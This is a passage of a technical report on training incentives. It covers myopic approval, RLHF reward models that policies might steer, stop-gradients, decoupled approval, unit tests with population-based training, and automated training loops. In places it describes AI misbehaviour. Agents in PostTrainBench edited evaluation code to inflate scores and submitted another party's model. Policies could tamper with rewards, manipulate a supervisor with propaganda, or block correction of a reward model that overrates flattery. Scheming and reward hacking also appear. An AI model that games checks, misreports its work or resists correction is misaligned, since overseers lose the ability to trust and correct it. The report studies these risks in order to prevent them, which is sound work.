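where s' is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. Take γ = 1 and the two actions from the start of this discussion, with an approval of 1 for A and 3 for B. After A, the best approval still available is 0, so A's reward is 1 − 0 = 1. After B it is 3, so B's reward is 3 − 3 = 0, and a reward of 3 follows at the next step. These are the original rewards. If approval accurately reflects the long-term value of each action, a myopic learner and an ordinary one end up doing the same thing.

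Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence assumes the model can't influence its own training. Suppose an action today sets tomorrow's score to a million. A return that includes tomorrow's score reinforces that action, but a myopic return doesn't. He thought a model was unlikely to discover such tampering by chance and would need to have the goal of tampering already. This exception is important for cross-update incentives because they arise exactly where a model's behaviour changes a learner that will later affect its score.

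Shah responded to the objection about workload by suggesting that the supervisor watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action, which Ngo calls semi-myopia. Ngo answered that this brings the old incentive back. If a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final state is excellent, the supervisor will approve of every action that led there, and training will reinforce them all. Earlier actions then get credit for a later outcome, as they do under an ordinary return. The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker supports Ngo's argument, and MONA's ban on observed outcomes reflects the same problem.

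Ngo thought that even pure forecasts could allow manipulation. He imagined a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book, and if it does so accurately, the propaganda may sway the supervisor. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but it would also be too vague for judging detailed work, such as choosing the right bolts for a rocket months before launch.

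Shah's main defence is that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game learned to circle forever and collect bonus points instead of finishing. A person approving individual moves would not have approved of going in circles. Shah also argues that most simple rewards give a model reason to gather power and resources, whereas approval does so only if the supervisor thinks it is a good idea.

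For example, suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points, and the reward function mistakenly pays 0.1 for a useless action that the model can repeat a thousand times. Under an ordinary return, repeating the action earns 100 points, so training favours it over the task. If a supervisor instead overrates the useless action by 0.1 every time, the mistake changes the model's choice only where the right action is less than 0.1 better.

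The advantage disappears if the supervisor calculates approval by adding up the same mistaken rewards, because it will then expect 100 points from the loop and approve of starting it. Ngo replied similarly that a supervisor who wants more berries, and approves of whatever leads to more berries, will also approve of gaining power. Shah answered that the supervisor would see the model seizing power and disapprove. Ngo said that a supervisor who could see this could just as well punish it with an ordinary reward. Demski suggested that what matters is how errors spread, since independent mistakes about separate actions are fairly harmless but a single mistake that feeds into many judgements is not.

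Much therefore depends on whether people can judge actions without predicting and rating their outcomes. Shah thought they often do, using habits and rules of thumb. He also expected overseers to be more capable than the models they train, with AI systems helping them break questions down or debate the answers. Ngo agreed that the result would depend on how well such assistance works. Both accepted that myopic training doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning myopic.

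By 2025, Farquhar, Shah and colleagues had accepted part of the objection about lost performance. They said that MONA would almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and would make it difficult or impossible to produce AlphaGo's "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder. For the systems of the time, they advised against MONA and preferred better monitoring. Their experiments can't show how much performance MONA loses, because in the tasks they chose, the extra reward from ordinary training came from hacking. A fair test would also include tasks with accurate rewards, where any extra reward is a real gain.

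The drawback should be smaller for a designer who only wants to block cross-update incentives. The supervisor can observe everything that happens before the next update, and the return can include it, so the supervisor has to forecast only what comes afterwards. In those forecasts, the supervisor would have to value the model's position as if every other learner's parameters stayed as they were before the update. That would keep the model's influence on those parameters out of the approval, as a stop-gradient keeps it out of a derivative. This does not prevent the camera hack or the trivial tests, which both raise the return within an episode, so the designer would need other defences against them.

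## Training a policy while its reward model is still learning

An overseer may be a model that keeps learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from a sample of people's judgements. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the ones people judged and the reward model's scores become less reliable, so developers often collect judgements on the new outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training.

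### The loop and its two gradients

A typical round has four steps:

1. The policy writes two or more answers to each prompt in a set.
2. People, or another model standing in for them, choose the answer they prefer.
3. The developer retrains the reward model to predict those choices.
4. The developer freezes the reward model and trains the policy to write new answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

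Step 3 usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%.

Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, J for the policy's average score and L for the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs. If retraining is a single gradient step of size η, the new reward model is φ' = φ − η ∂L/∂φ. The policy's gradient then takes one of two forms:

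- Reward model frozen: ∂J/∂θ
- Reward model's update included: ∂J/∂θ − η (∂J/∂φ') × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

The last factor measures how a change in the policy's outputs would change the reward model's step. If the reward model trains until it converges, the inverse of its matrix of second derivatives replaces η.

Ordinary RLHF uses the frozen form, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the reward model's update.

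Gauthier and colleagues show that including the extra term, their parameter-steering part, amounts to changing the reward for each output y:

r(y) + ḡ · I(y)

Here I(y) is the influence of output y, the direction in which the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score. An output therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise that average.

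### Which learner anticipates the other

Several methods go beyond the frozen form and let one learner account for the other's response. They are called bilevel methods, or Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader has the incentive to steer the follower, and in most of these methods the leader is the reward model.

In *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), the policy trains on the current reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to predict human choices between examples of behaviour, which come from the policy trained on its rewards. Its gradient therefore has one part that fits the choices and another that accounts for how changing the rewards would change the policy, and so the data. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that earlier pipelines had the wrong objective because they ignored the second part. Including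 it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63% on simulated robot tasks with simulated raters.

PARL gives the policy no incentive to influence the reward model, but its formula does give the reward model an incentive to influence the policy. The reward model scores better when the policy produces comparisons that are easy to predict. Suppose it assigns the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.9 in one kind of comparison and 0.6 in another. Its log scores are −0.11 and −0.51, so the extra part of the gradient favours rewards that make the easy kind more common, even if the reward model would learn more from the hard kind. The same incentive can lead a recommender to make its users more predictable.

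*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same set-up but combines leader and follower in one model. When a policy has fully optimised a reward under the usual penalty, that reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from the ratio of the policy's new probabilities to its original ones. One set of parameters can therefore serve as both policy and reward model. The extra part of the gradient now applies to the language model itself, and gives the policy credit for shaping its own training data by training it to write pairs of answers whose ranking it can predict.

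The newest successors keep the reward model as the leader but need less computation. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives and test their method by fine-tuning a small language model to write happy tweets. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid second derivatives, by training one policy on the current reward and another on the same reward plus a small multiple, c, of the reward model's own objective. The algorithm measures how strongly the reward parameters affect each policy's return, then divides the difference by c to recover the term for the policy's response. The code never differentiates through the policy's training, so a reviewer who looks only for a missing stop-gradient would not find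 the incentive this term creates.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the provider of the reward model the leader. The provider knows what the user wants but may give the language model a different reward, chosen for how the language model will respond to it.

In a smaller group of methods, the policy moves first and the reward model follows. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes one such method for language models, STA-RLHF. Gauthier and colleagues use the same order.

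| Method | Whose response the method anticipates | Which learner gains a reason to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF in rounds | Neither | Neither |
| PARL, Zeng and colleagues, Gaur and colleagues | The policy's | The reward model |
| SAIL | The policy's | The single model that plays both parts |
| Wang and colleagues | The policy's | The provider of the reward model |
| STA-RLHF, Gauthier and colleagues | The reward model's | The policy |

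### How many rounds to credit

Whether the policy learns to influence the reward model also depends on how many rounds its return covers. Suppose a certain style of output lowers the policy's reward by 1 point now, but training on it makes the reward model score the policy's outputs 0.3 points higher in each later round.

| Later rounds in the return | Credit for the style |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.1 |
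| 4 | +0.2 |
| 10 | +2 |

Training favours the style if the return includes at least four later rounds. If the return ends with the current round, training never favours it, however large the later gain. If the return includes all later rounds, discounted by γ per round, training favours the style when γ is above about 0.77.

In ordinary RLHF, each episode ends when an answer receives its single score, so by default the return includes no rewards from after the reward model is next retrained. It could include them if a task continued past a retraining.

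The order of the steps can also cause the policy to be rewarded for influencing the reward model. In step 4, the policy should learn from new answers. If the developer saves money by reusing the answers from step 1, and scores them with the reward model that has just trained on them, each answer's score includes that answer's effect on the reward model. In the example, the style's credit would rise from −1 to −0.7 without any reward from a later round. A style with a stronger effect could receive positive credit.

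### Designs that take away the gain

Ending the return at every retraining is awkward for long tasks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies designs that leave an agent with no reason to tamper with its rewards. One design scores future behaviour with the current reward function, even if a different function will be in force by then. A developer could keep a copy of the round-one reward model and use it to score work that finishes after a retraining. The style's effect on later reward models then adds nothing to its credit, which is −1 however many rounds the return covers.

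This can create the opposite incentive, to keep the reward model as it is. Suppose the current reward model overrates flattery by 0.5 points, and the next retraining would correct this and lead the policy to stop flattering. The policy would then score 0.5 points lower under the old model in every later round. An output that scores 1 point lower now but prevents the correction would gain 2 points over four later rounds, so training would favour it. To avoid this, the developer also has to leave the policy's own later updates out of the calculation, for example by updating the policy only after it has finished the task.

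The current reward function does not protect against an agent that corrupts the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering that needs its own solution.

In ordinary training from approval, the overseer rates the action the agent takes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an alternative, decoupled approval, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent draws a separate "query" action from its policy, and the overseer rates that action instead of the one the agent carries out.

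Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the overseer gives on that step. With ordinary approval, tampering gets 10 and work gets 1. Now suppose the agent tampers on 10% of steps, but draws the action to be rated independently of the action it takes. Tampering then adds an average of 1 point to each action's rating, so work averages 2, tampering averages 1, and training favours work.

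The calculation assumes that tampering can't favour particular queries. If the 10 points went only to queries about tampering, both actions would average 1 point, and training would favour tampering once the agent tampered on more than 10% of steps.

The same separation would work in the RLHF loop. The developer would send one sample of answers to the raters and train the policy on another. Any rise in later scores would then come from different answers from the ones that get the credit, so on average it would not favour the style, even if the return covered four later rounds. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that decoupled approval acts as a stop-gradient in front of the approval signal, and that it can be used when the score can't be differentiated.

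*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that perfect decoupling is impossible. An overseer has to learn something about an action to judge it, and whatever it learns changes its state of mind. Giving it less information limits this change but makes its judgements worse. This is a smaller problem for a reward model than for a person, because a reward model's parameters change when it is retrained, not when it scores an answer.

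Stuart Armstrong and colleagues went further in 2020 and asked for reward learning that the policy cannot influence, so that what the reward model learns would depend only on facts the policy's actions can't change. The simplest way to get close to this is to label only answers from a fixed model. The 0.3 points in the example then become 0, which removes the incentive. The other designs only hide it, and an outer loop that selects policies by their later scores could reveal it again.

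However, a reward model that is never trained on the new policy's outputs becomes less accurate at scoring them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. If the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the first policy's outputs differs from the best fit to a later policy's outputs, and this error carries over into the policy's gradient. The paper corrects for this by giving old examples more weight when the current policy is more likely to produce them. But this lets the policy influence its reward model again, because producing one kind of answer more often gives the old labels for that kind more weight, even if nobody collects new ones.

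Training the reward model on a mix of labels from many policies' outputs is a partial remedy. If one policy supplied a tenth of the data and its effect shrank in proportion, the gain would fall to 0.03 a round, and the style would need 34 later rounds to produce a net gain. Treutlein and Hudson prove a related result for prediction markets. A trader with little weight in the market can barely move its price, so in equilibrium that trader reports something close to the true probability.

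### Where training settles

If developers collect fresh labels each round, the policy still determines what its reward model learns from. Ending the return at the end of the round, or decoupling the samples, only stops training from rewarding the policy for using that influence.

Treutlein and Hudson worked out what this leads to for a simpler learner, which forecasts an event that its own forecast affects. For instance, suppose that when the forecaster gives a probability p, the event happens with probability 0.4 + 0.4p, and training minimises the squared error. With a stop-gradient on the event's probability, each update moves the forecast towards the event's current probability. The forecast settles at p = 2/3, where the event happens two thirds of the time and the expected error is 0.222. If training counts the forecast's influence on the event, the forecast settles at p = 1. The event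 then happens only 80% of the time, but the expected error is lower, at 0.2, because the forecast has made the event more predictable.

In performative prediction terms, 2/3 is performatively stable and 1 is performatively optimal. Treutlein and Hudson prove that the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, which are forecasts that remain accurate after influencing the event. Training with the stop-gradient converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and if a small rise in the forecast at that point raises the event's probability by a smaller amount. Training on the average of all past errors can also converge only to fixed points. Policy gradients on the expected score bypass the stop-gradient, as they did in the daily game, and lead to the optimal forecast.

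There may be several fixed points, and the stop-gradient doesn't determine which one training reaches. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the result depends on where training starts and on the details of the procedure. They consider this an advantage over a forecaster that picks the outcome it can score best on, provided the fixed points are likely to be safe.

Their proofs concern forecasts, but a reward model can produce a similar pattern. Let s be the share of last round's labelled outputs in a certain style. Suppose the reward model learns a spurious link and scores outputs in that style s − 0.5 and all others 0. With the reward model frozen, the slope of the average score with respect to s is s − 0.5. A policy that starts with s = 0.4 has a slope of −0.1 and drops the style, while one that starts at 0.6 has a slope of +0.1 and ends up always using it. In both cases the process then stops,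 because updating the policy or the reward model no longer changes anything.

If the policy's gradient includes the reward model's response, the average score is s(s − 0.5) and its slope is 2s − 0.5. At s = 0.4 the slope is +0.3, so training now increases the style because doing so moves the reward model toward rewarding it. The cut prevents this for any start between 0.25 and 0.5. A policy that starts at 0.6 increases the style with or without the cut, so a designer who cuts the incentive still has to check which habits the policy starts with.

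The reward model also lacks the forecaster's guarantee that every fixed point is accurate. Here it can converge to giving half a point to a worthless style.

### Entrenched errors

Gauthier and colleagues argue that dropping the steering term causes such errors, but their tests suggest that other changes can prevent many of them. In one simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space with a single peak in true quality, and the reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With 256 units per layer, the problem largely disappeared. Keeping all past data instead of the latest 50 examples also brought the policy close to the peak, although increasing the number of recent examples kept from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The improvement with a larger network fits the analysis by Ackermann,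 Ishida and Sugiyama, since a reward model that can represent people's preferences should change its judgements less when the data shifts.

The correction that Gauthier and colleagues tested is also safer than the full steering term. The full term requires the inverse of an enormous matrix and counts an output's effect on the scores of all the others. Their approximation counts only how retraining on an output would change that output's own score. With a squared-error loss, it equals

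−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where U is the output's true quality and ∇r is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters. The squared length can't be negative, so the output loses reward if the reward model overrates it and gains reward if the reward model underrates it. It gets no credit for making the grader overrate something else, which the full term could give. The experiments therefore support discounting known errors more than they support training a policy to steer its grader.

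In practice, nobody knows U. In their language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues tried two versions, each trained once. The first queried the model that supplied the preference labels whenever it chose between candidate answers. A separate judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary RLHF on 440 of 817 questions, and preferred ordinary RLHF's answers on 256. But ordinary RLHF doesn't query the labelling model at that point, so part of the gain may come from the extra information. The second version estimated the error from how the last retraining had changed the reward model's scores. It won on 242 questions, lost on 201 and tied on 374.

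That second version uses only reward models that already exist, so a designer can combine it with a return that stops at the end of the round. Its simplest form adds a bonus for any output whose score has just risen. The bonus helps if the new labels moved the reward model closer to the truth. If a spurious link is spreading instead, as when s rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the style's score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the bonus makes the style take over faster.

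## Testing for incentives that survive the cuts

Someone reading the code for a training run can miss a cross-update incentive, because one overlooked path is enough for training to credit an earlier action for a later result. Krueger and colleagues instead run the whole training algorithm in an environment where a learner can give up some performance now for more later, and check whether it learns to do so.

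They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of software. When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive on a realistic task, it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden or the learner has tried and failed to follow it. The unit tests leave so little to learn that a learner should easily follow any incentive that is revealed.

### The prediction test and the dilemma test

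In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with squared error as its loss. Both numbers have mean zero, so the best prediction for the present step is 0 for each. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while the variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden switch is on and 0 when it is off. The switch is off at the next step if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, and on otherwise.

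A learner can therefore predict y₂ badly to make y₁ easy. Suppose σ² = 1 and the loss is the sum of the two squared errors. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average loss of 2. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to its loss on y₂ but reduces its loss on y₁ to 0, so its average loss is about 1.25. The learner fails the test to the extent that its predictions for y₂ exceed 0.5.

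In the dilemma test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now than cooperating, but cooperating adds a whole point to its next reward. If the agent cooperates with a constant probability p, its average reward is −(1 − p)/2, which rises from −0.5 when it always defects to 0 when it always cooperates.

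The agent trains with a discount factor of zero, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because training has then reinforced an action for a reward the objective was supposed to exclude. The agent observes nothing, not even its last move, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also varied how much immediate reward an agent gives up by cooperating. When it gives up nothing, or gains reward immediately, even a perfectly myopic agent may cooperate. These versions are controls that help distinguish a systematic tendency to seek later reward from noise or poor optimisation.

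### Which learners fail

The baseline learners were stochastic gradient descent in the prediction test and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, in the dilemma test. The experimenters then added outer loops and, separately, tried Q-learning.

| Learner | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Prediction | Passes |
| REINFORCE with γ = 0 | Dilemma | Passes |
| Either of these inside population-based training | Both | Often fails with large populations and short intervals |
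| REINFORCE with γ = 0 inside a second REINFORCE loop | Dilemma | Can fail if the outer loop adds up more than one reward |
| Q-learning with γ = 0 | Dilemma | Fails in 10 of 30 runs |

Gradient descent passes because the gradient for the y₂ prediction contains only the error on y₂, not the lower loss on y₁ at the next step. REINFORCE passes because of the cancellation worked out for the daily game.

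Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T updates, it ranks them by their latest result, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In these tests, the ranking used only the loss or reward from the last step of the interval. The learners kept their myopic objectives, yet many ended up predicting more than 0.5 for y₂ or cooperating with their future selves.

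PBT affects the result more than most methods for tuning a learner, because it copies the parameters as well as the settings, and does so many times in one run. It can therefore keep a policy that the learners' own gradients would have removed.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma test and found that cooperation required a large enough population and a short enough interval. They expected this because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a short interval gives PBT more opportunities to copy it.

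A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose one learner in a population of 1,000 cooperates often, and such learners always rank in the top fifth. Each selection copies all of them once, so there are 256 after eight selections, and they fill the population four selections later. This takes 12 updates with T = 1. With T = 100 it takes 1,200, and throughout that time each learner's own gradient pushes it back towards defecting. A population of ten may never contain such a learner.

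### How one reward can carry information about the past

PBT caused failures even with T = 1, when the ranking covers a single step, so a longer time horizon can't explain those failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking picks up a correlation between a learner's policy and its latest reward. That reward depends partly on the learner's previous move, which it probably chose with almost the same policy. By the formula above, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45, so even a ranking by one reward tends to favour the more cooperative learner.

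Another experiment tested whether a longer horizon can also cause failures. It replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of the last T rewards. Learners in this loop cooperated only when T was above 1. An outer loop can therefore undo a myopic objective either by adding up rewards from several steps or by comparing learners whose present rewards reflect their past behaviour.

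### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, starts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. The method requires more copies than there are steps between selections, so that no learner returns to a copy within that interval. It also assumes that the copies don't affect one another.

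They illustrate PBT's effect with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. PBT selects after every step, and there are no gradient updates. The table follows their example to the end and adds this report's own calculation of the same case with swapping.

| Round | Defectors without swapping | Defectors with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
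| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 |

In both cases the defector earns 0.5 in the first round, the highest reward in the group, and PBT copies it. Without swapping, each defector soon faces its own earlier defection and earns −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so PBT overwrites the defectors one after the other. With swapping, a defector moves to another copy of the environment. A cooperator eventually enters a copy where a defector has just acted, earns −1 and ranks last, and PBT replaces it with a defector.

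In the experiments, context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was with ten learners and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this. Chance may play a part, since copying two winners at every step can quickly fill a group of ten with near-identical policies, whatever those policies are. An agent that cooperates 20% of the time passes the test, but learners without PBT almost never cooperated, so their results are a better standard than the 50% line.

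### The news recommender

Context swapping didn't work in a less artificial experiment. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a user would click. When a user saw an article at the top of the page, users of that type became more interested in its topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return, which changed the mix of users.

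The experiment compared groups of 20 recommenders trained with and without PBT, in 20 matched trials. PBT ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. With PBT, they became accurate sooner and were more accurate overall. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster with PBT, and interests changed more in total. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

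Better recommenders might change their users more even without an incentive to do so, so the experimenters compared recommenders with the same accuracy. PBT was associated with less change in users below 60% accuracy and more change above it. They report that this pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than users' interests did. They infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. If so, a designer who tests a small model on a realistic task may miss an incentive that a larger model would follow.

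Swapping the recommenders between sites did not noticeably reduce the changes caused by PBT. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. The 20 sites started with identical users, but each recommender changed its own users differently, so a policy that worked well on one site worked poorly on the next. In the dilemma test, by contrast, every copy keeps the same payoffs, and only the last move differs. Context swapping is useful when a designer can keep the copies interchangeable, for example in a simulator, and much less useful with groups of real people.

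### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning failed the dilemma test in ten of 30 runs, even without an outer loop. In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent explored on 10% of steps by choosing at random between the two actions. On the other steps, it took the action with the higher Q-value, which is the agent's running average of the rewards that action had earned.

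As in the daily game, these averages include the effects of the agent's previous moves. The following arithmetic is original. With 10% exploration, the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time, and the same odds apply to its previous move. If it kept the same preference for long enough, the averages would tend towards these values:

| Preferred action | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) |
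|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.45 |
| Defect | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95 | 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.5) = −0.45 |

Cooperation doesn't last, because while the agent prefers to cooperate, Q(defect) moves towards 0.45 and Q(cooperate) towards −0.05. Q(defect) rises slowly, since the agent defects only about once in 20 steps. When it passes Q(cooperate), the agent starts to defect on almost every step. Most defections then follow another defection and earn −0.5, so Q(defect) falls quickly towards −0.45. As soon as it drops below Q(cooperate), the agent goes back to cooperating.

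The two values therefore stay close together. In the failed runs, both hovered around −0.07. If each action's average reward is −0.07, the agent's overall average is too, and solving −(1 − p)/2 = −0.07 gives p = 0.86, which is within the observed 80–90%.

Constant defection is stable because Q(defect), at −0.45, is greater than Q(cooperate), at −0.95. The runs that passed ended near these values, at about −0.45 and −0.92. Which of the two outcomes a run reaches probably depends on early luck. Each return to cooperation starts with a reward of −1, and when Q(cooperate) averages only a few rewards, one or two of these −1 rewards can pull it below −0.45 permanently.

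The failure also depends on the starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and earning −0.5, and set its previous move to "cooperate". The agent always learned to defect without this start, but with it, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, although they haven't proved that it would last forever. Context swapping eliminated the failures. The previous move then belongs to another learner, so an agent that starts to defect no longer lowers its own next reward.

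These results show that a small number of test runs can miss a failure. If an algorithm fails in a third of runs, five runs will all pass 13% of the time, and a designer who happens to choose a harmless starting point will never see a failure.

### Who gets the benefit of a sacrifice

The baseline learners in the unit tests have almost no internal structure. *Partial Agency* gives a reason to expect larger networks to behave the same way under ordinary gradient descent. It argues that when one part of a network sacrifices its own performance to make a later question easier, other parts, which Demski compares to parasites, can benefit from the easier question without making the same sacrifice.

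Whether the sacrifice survives depends partly on how many parts of the network share the credit for it. Suppose one part raises the loss on question 1 by 1 and lowers the loss on question 2 by 3, and the gradient on question 2 divides the credit equally among the K parts that can exploit the easier question, including the one that made the sacrifice. That part's net credit is 3/K − 1, so it grows stronger if K is 1 or 2, stays the same if K is 3, and weakens if K is larger.

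One reply to the post attributed the effect to supervised learning's assumption that examples are independent of each other. Demski answered that the effect also appears without that assumption. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weights every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. If the leading hypothesis gives up accuracy to make later data predictable, a minor hypothesis can also predict that later data without having given up the accuracy. The minor hypothesis then gains weight until the leading one has too little influence to manipulate anything.

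Demski makes an exception for a network that contains a single coherent optimiser, a structure that searches for ways to achieve some goal. All the gradients then pass through that structure, and the rest of the network lacks the information to exploit its strategy. This is the case K = 1, where sacrificing 1 gains 3. He adds that such an optimiser might still be myopic, and might never get a chance to influence its later data.

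The unit tests can't detect this exception because they use a policy with one parameter, which has no competing parts and no room for an optimiser. Passing them is evidence about which behaviour the training algorithm reinforces, and it has to be combined with other evidence about what a large network has learned.

Another commenter suggested that evolutionary algorithms would favour behaviour that lowers later losses. Demski doubted that this behaviour would last, since mutation could remove it, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. The PBT experiments show that selection can still favour such behaviour in a simple setting. PBT copies whole learners, so a learner that makes a sacrifice also keeps the benefit, as with K = 1. Context swapping gives the benefit to a different learner, which recreates the parasites that protect gradient descent.

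### Outer loops in current training

Developers' outer loops may compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters), hyperparameters such as the learning rate, or whole training recipes. By 2026, researchers had automated much of this for language models.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied PBT to language models, where it had seen little use. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each copy's validation score was compared with the others' after the same amount of computing time. A copy in the bottom quarter got new settings if it was somewhat behind the best, and received the parameters of a strong copy if it was far behind. On puzzles, general reasoning problems and two sets of tool-use tasks, this produced better models than eight separate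 runs with the same computing budget. On the puzzles, the population also kept improving when it started from badly chosen settings, while separate runs lost their early gains.

This is the kind of outer loop that failed the unit tests, but here the validation tasks are fixed, so nothing a model does in training can make them easier. The setup has no equivalent of the switch in the prediction test or the previous move in the dilemma test. The incentive to change later tasks is therefore absent, not just hidden, which is safer. The loop still favours models that do well after further updates, and in principle that could include a model whose behaviour in training protects it from updates that would lower its score. The population is also smaller than any Krueger and colleagues tried, and the rules for overwriting a learner are stricter.

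Language models now run some of these loops. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents edit training recipes, launch runs and use the measurements to plan more runs. People choose none of the trials once the process starts. *Athanor* (2026) gives agents a similar role in post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. It notes that some earlier systems did not keep a final evaluation sealed off from the agents.

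The agent running a loop can also corrupt the score used for selection. *PostTrainBench* (2026) asked agents to post-train small models and found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max, when given ten hours, gamed one of the benchmarks for three of the four base models. With simpler prompts, one agent had edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another had submitted a downloaded model that someone else had trained. If this happens, a designer who has checked the intended score knows little about what the loop actually selects for.

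The unit tests are more directly relevant when people supply the score. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents first post-train a model, then refine it using feedback from human users. People can change between rounds, as the users of the simulated news site did. If the same people judged successive versions, an early version could change their tastes in a way that helped a later one. The comparisons in *RSI Arena* are blind, so raters can't favour a model by name, but their tastes can still change.

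### How strong is selection across runs?

Carlsmith expects selection across runs to be weak compared with gradient descent, and thinks it can generally be ignored when estimating the chance of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power later. Some recent evidence supports him. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents to post-train a model, which averaged only 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations each. Picking the best of 14 candidates supplies less than 4 bits of information (log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8), while gradient descent adjusts every trainable parameter at every update.

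*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that selecting finished models also differs in kind from training them to pass a test. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. If a developer trains models at random from the list and keeps the first that passes, the chance that it is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

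If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, gradient descent may find a small change that lets a misaligned model pass, and the chance probably stays near 10%. Real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they fall somewhere between the two. This is also a reason to use the unit tests to reject training algorithms rather than add them to the loss.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the program that controls an AI research agent. An outer loop tested each rewrite on hidden data and kept it only if the score improved. Over eight days, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Reward hacking on a separate family of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop never measured it.

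So seven selections were enough to produce a large shift in a behaviour nobody was selecting for. The shift happened to be welcome, which may be partly because the agent never observes the scores used to choose between rewrites. These selections were also more powerful than their number suggests, because a capable model wrote each candidate on purpose. Random changes to a learning rate would contain far less information. The loop changed the program around the model but not its parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

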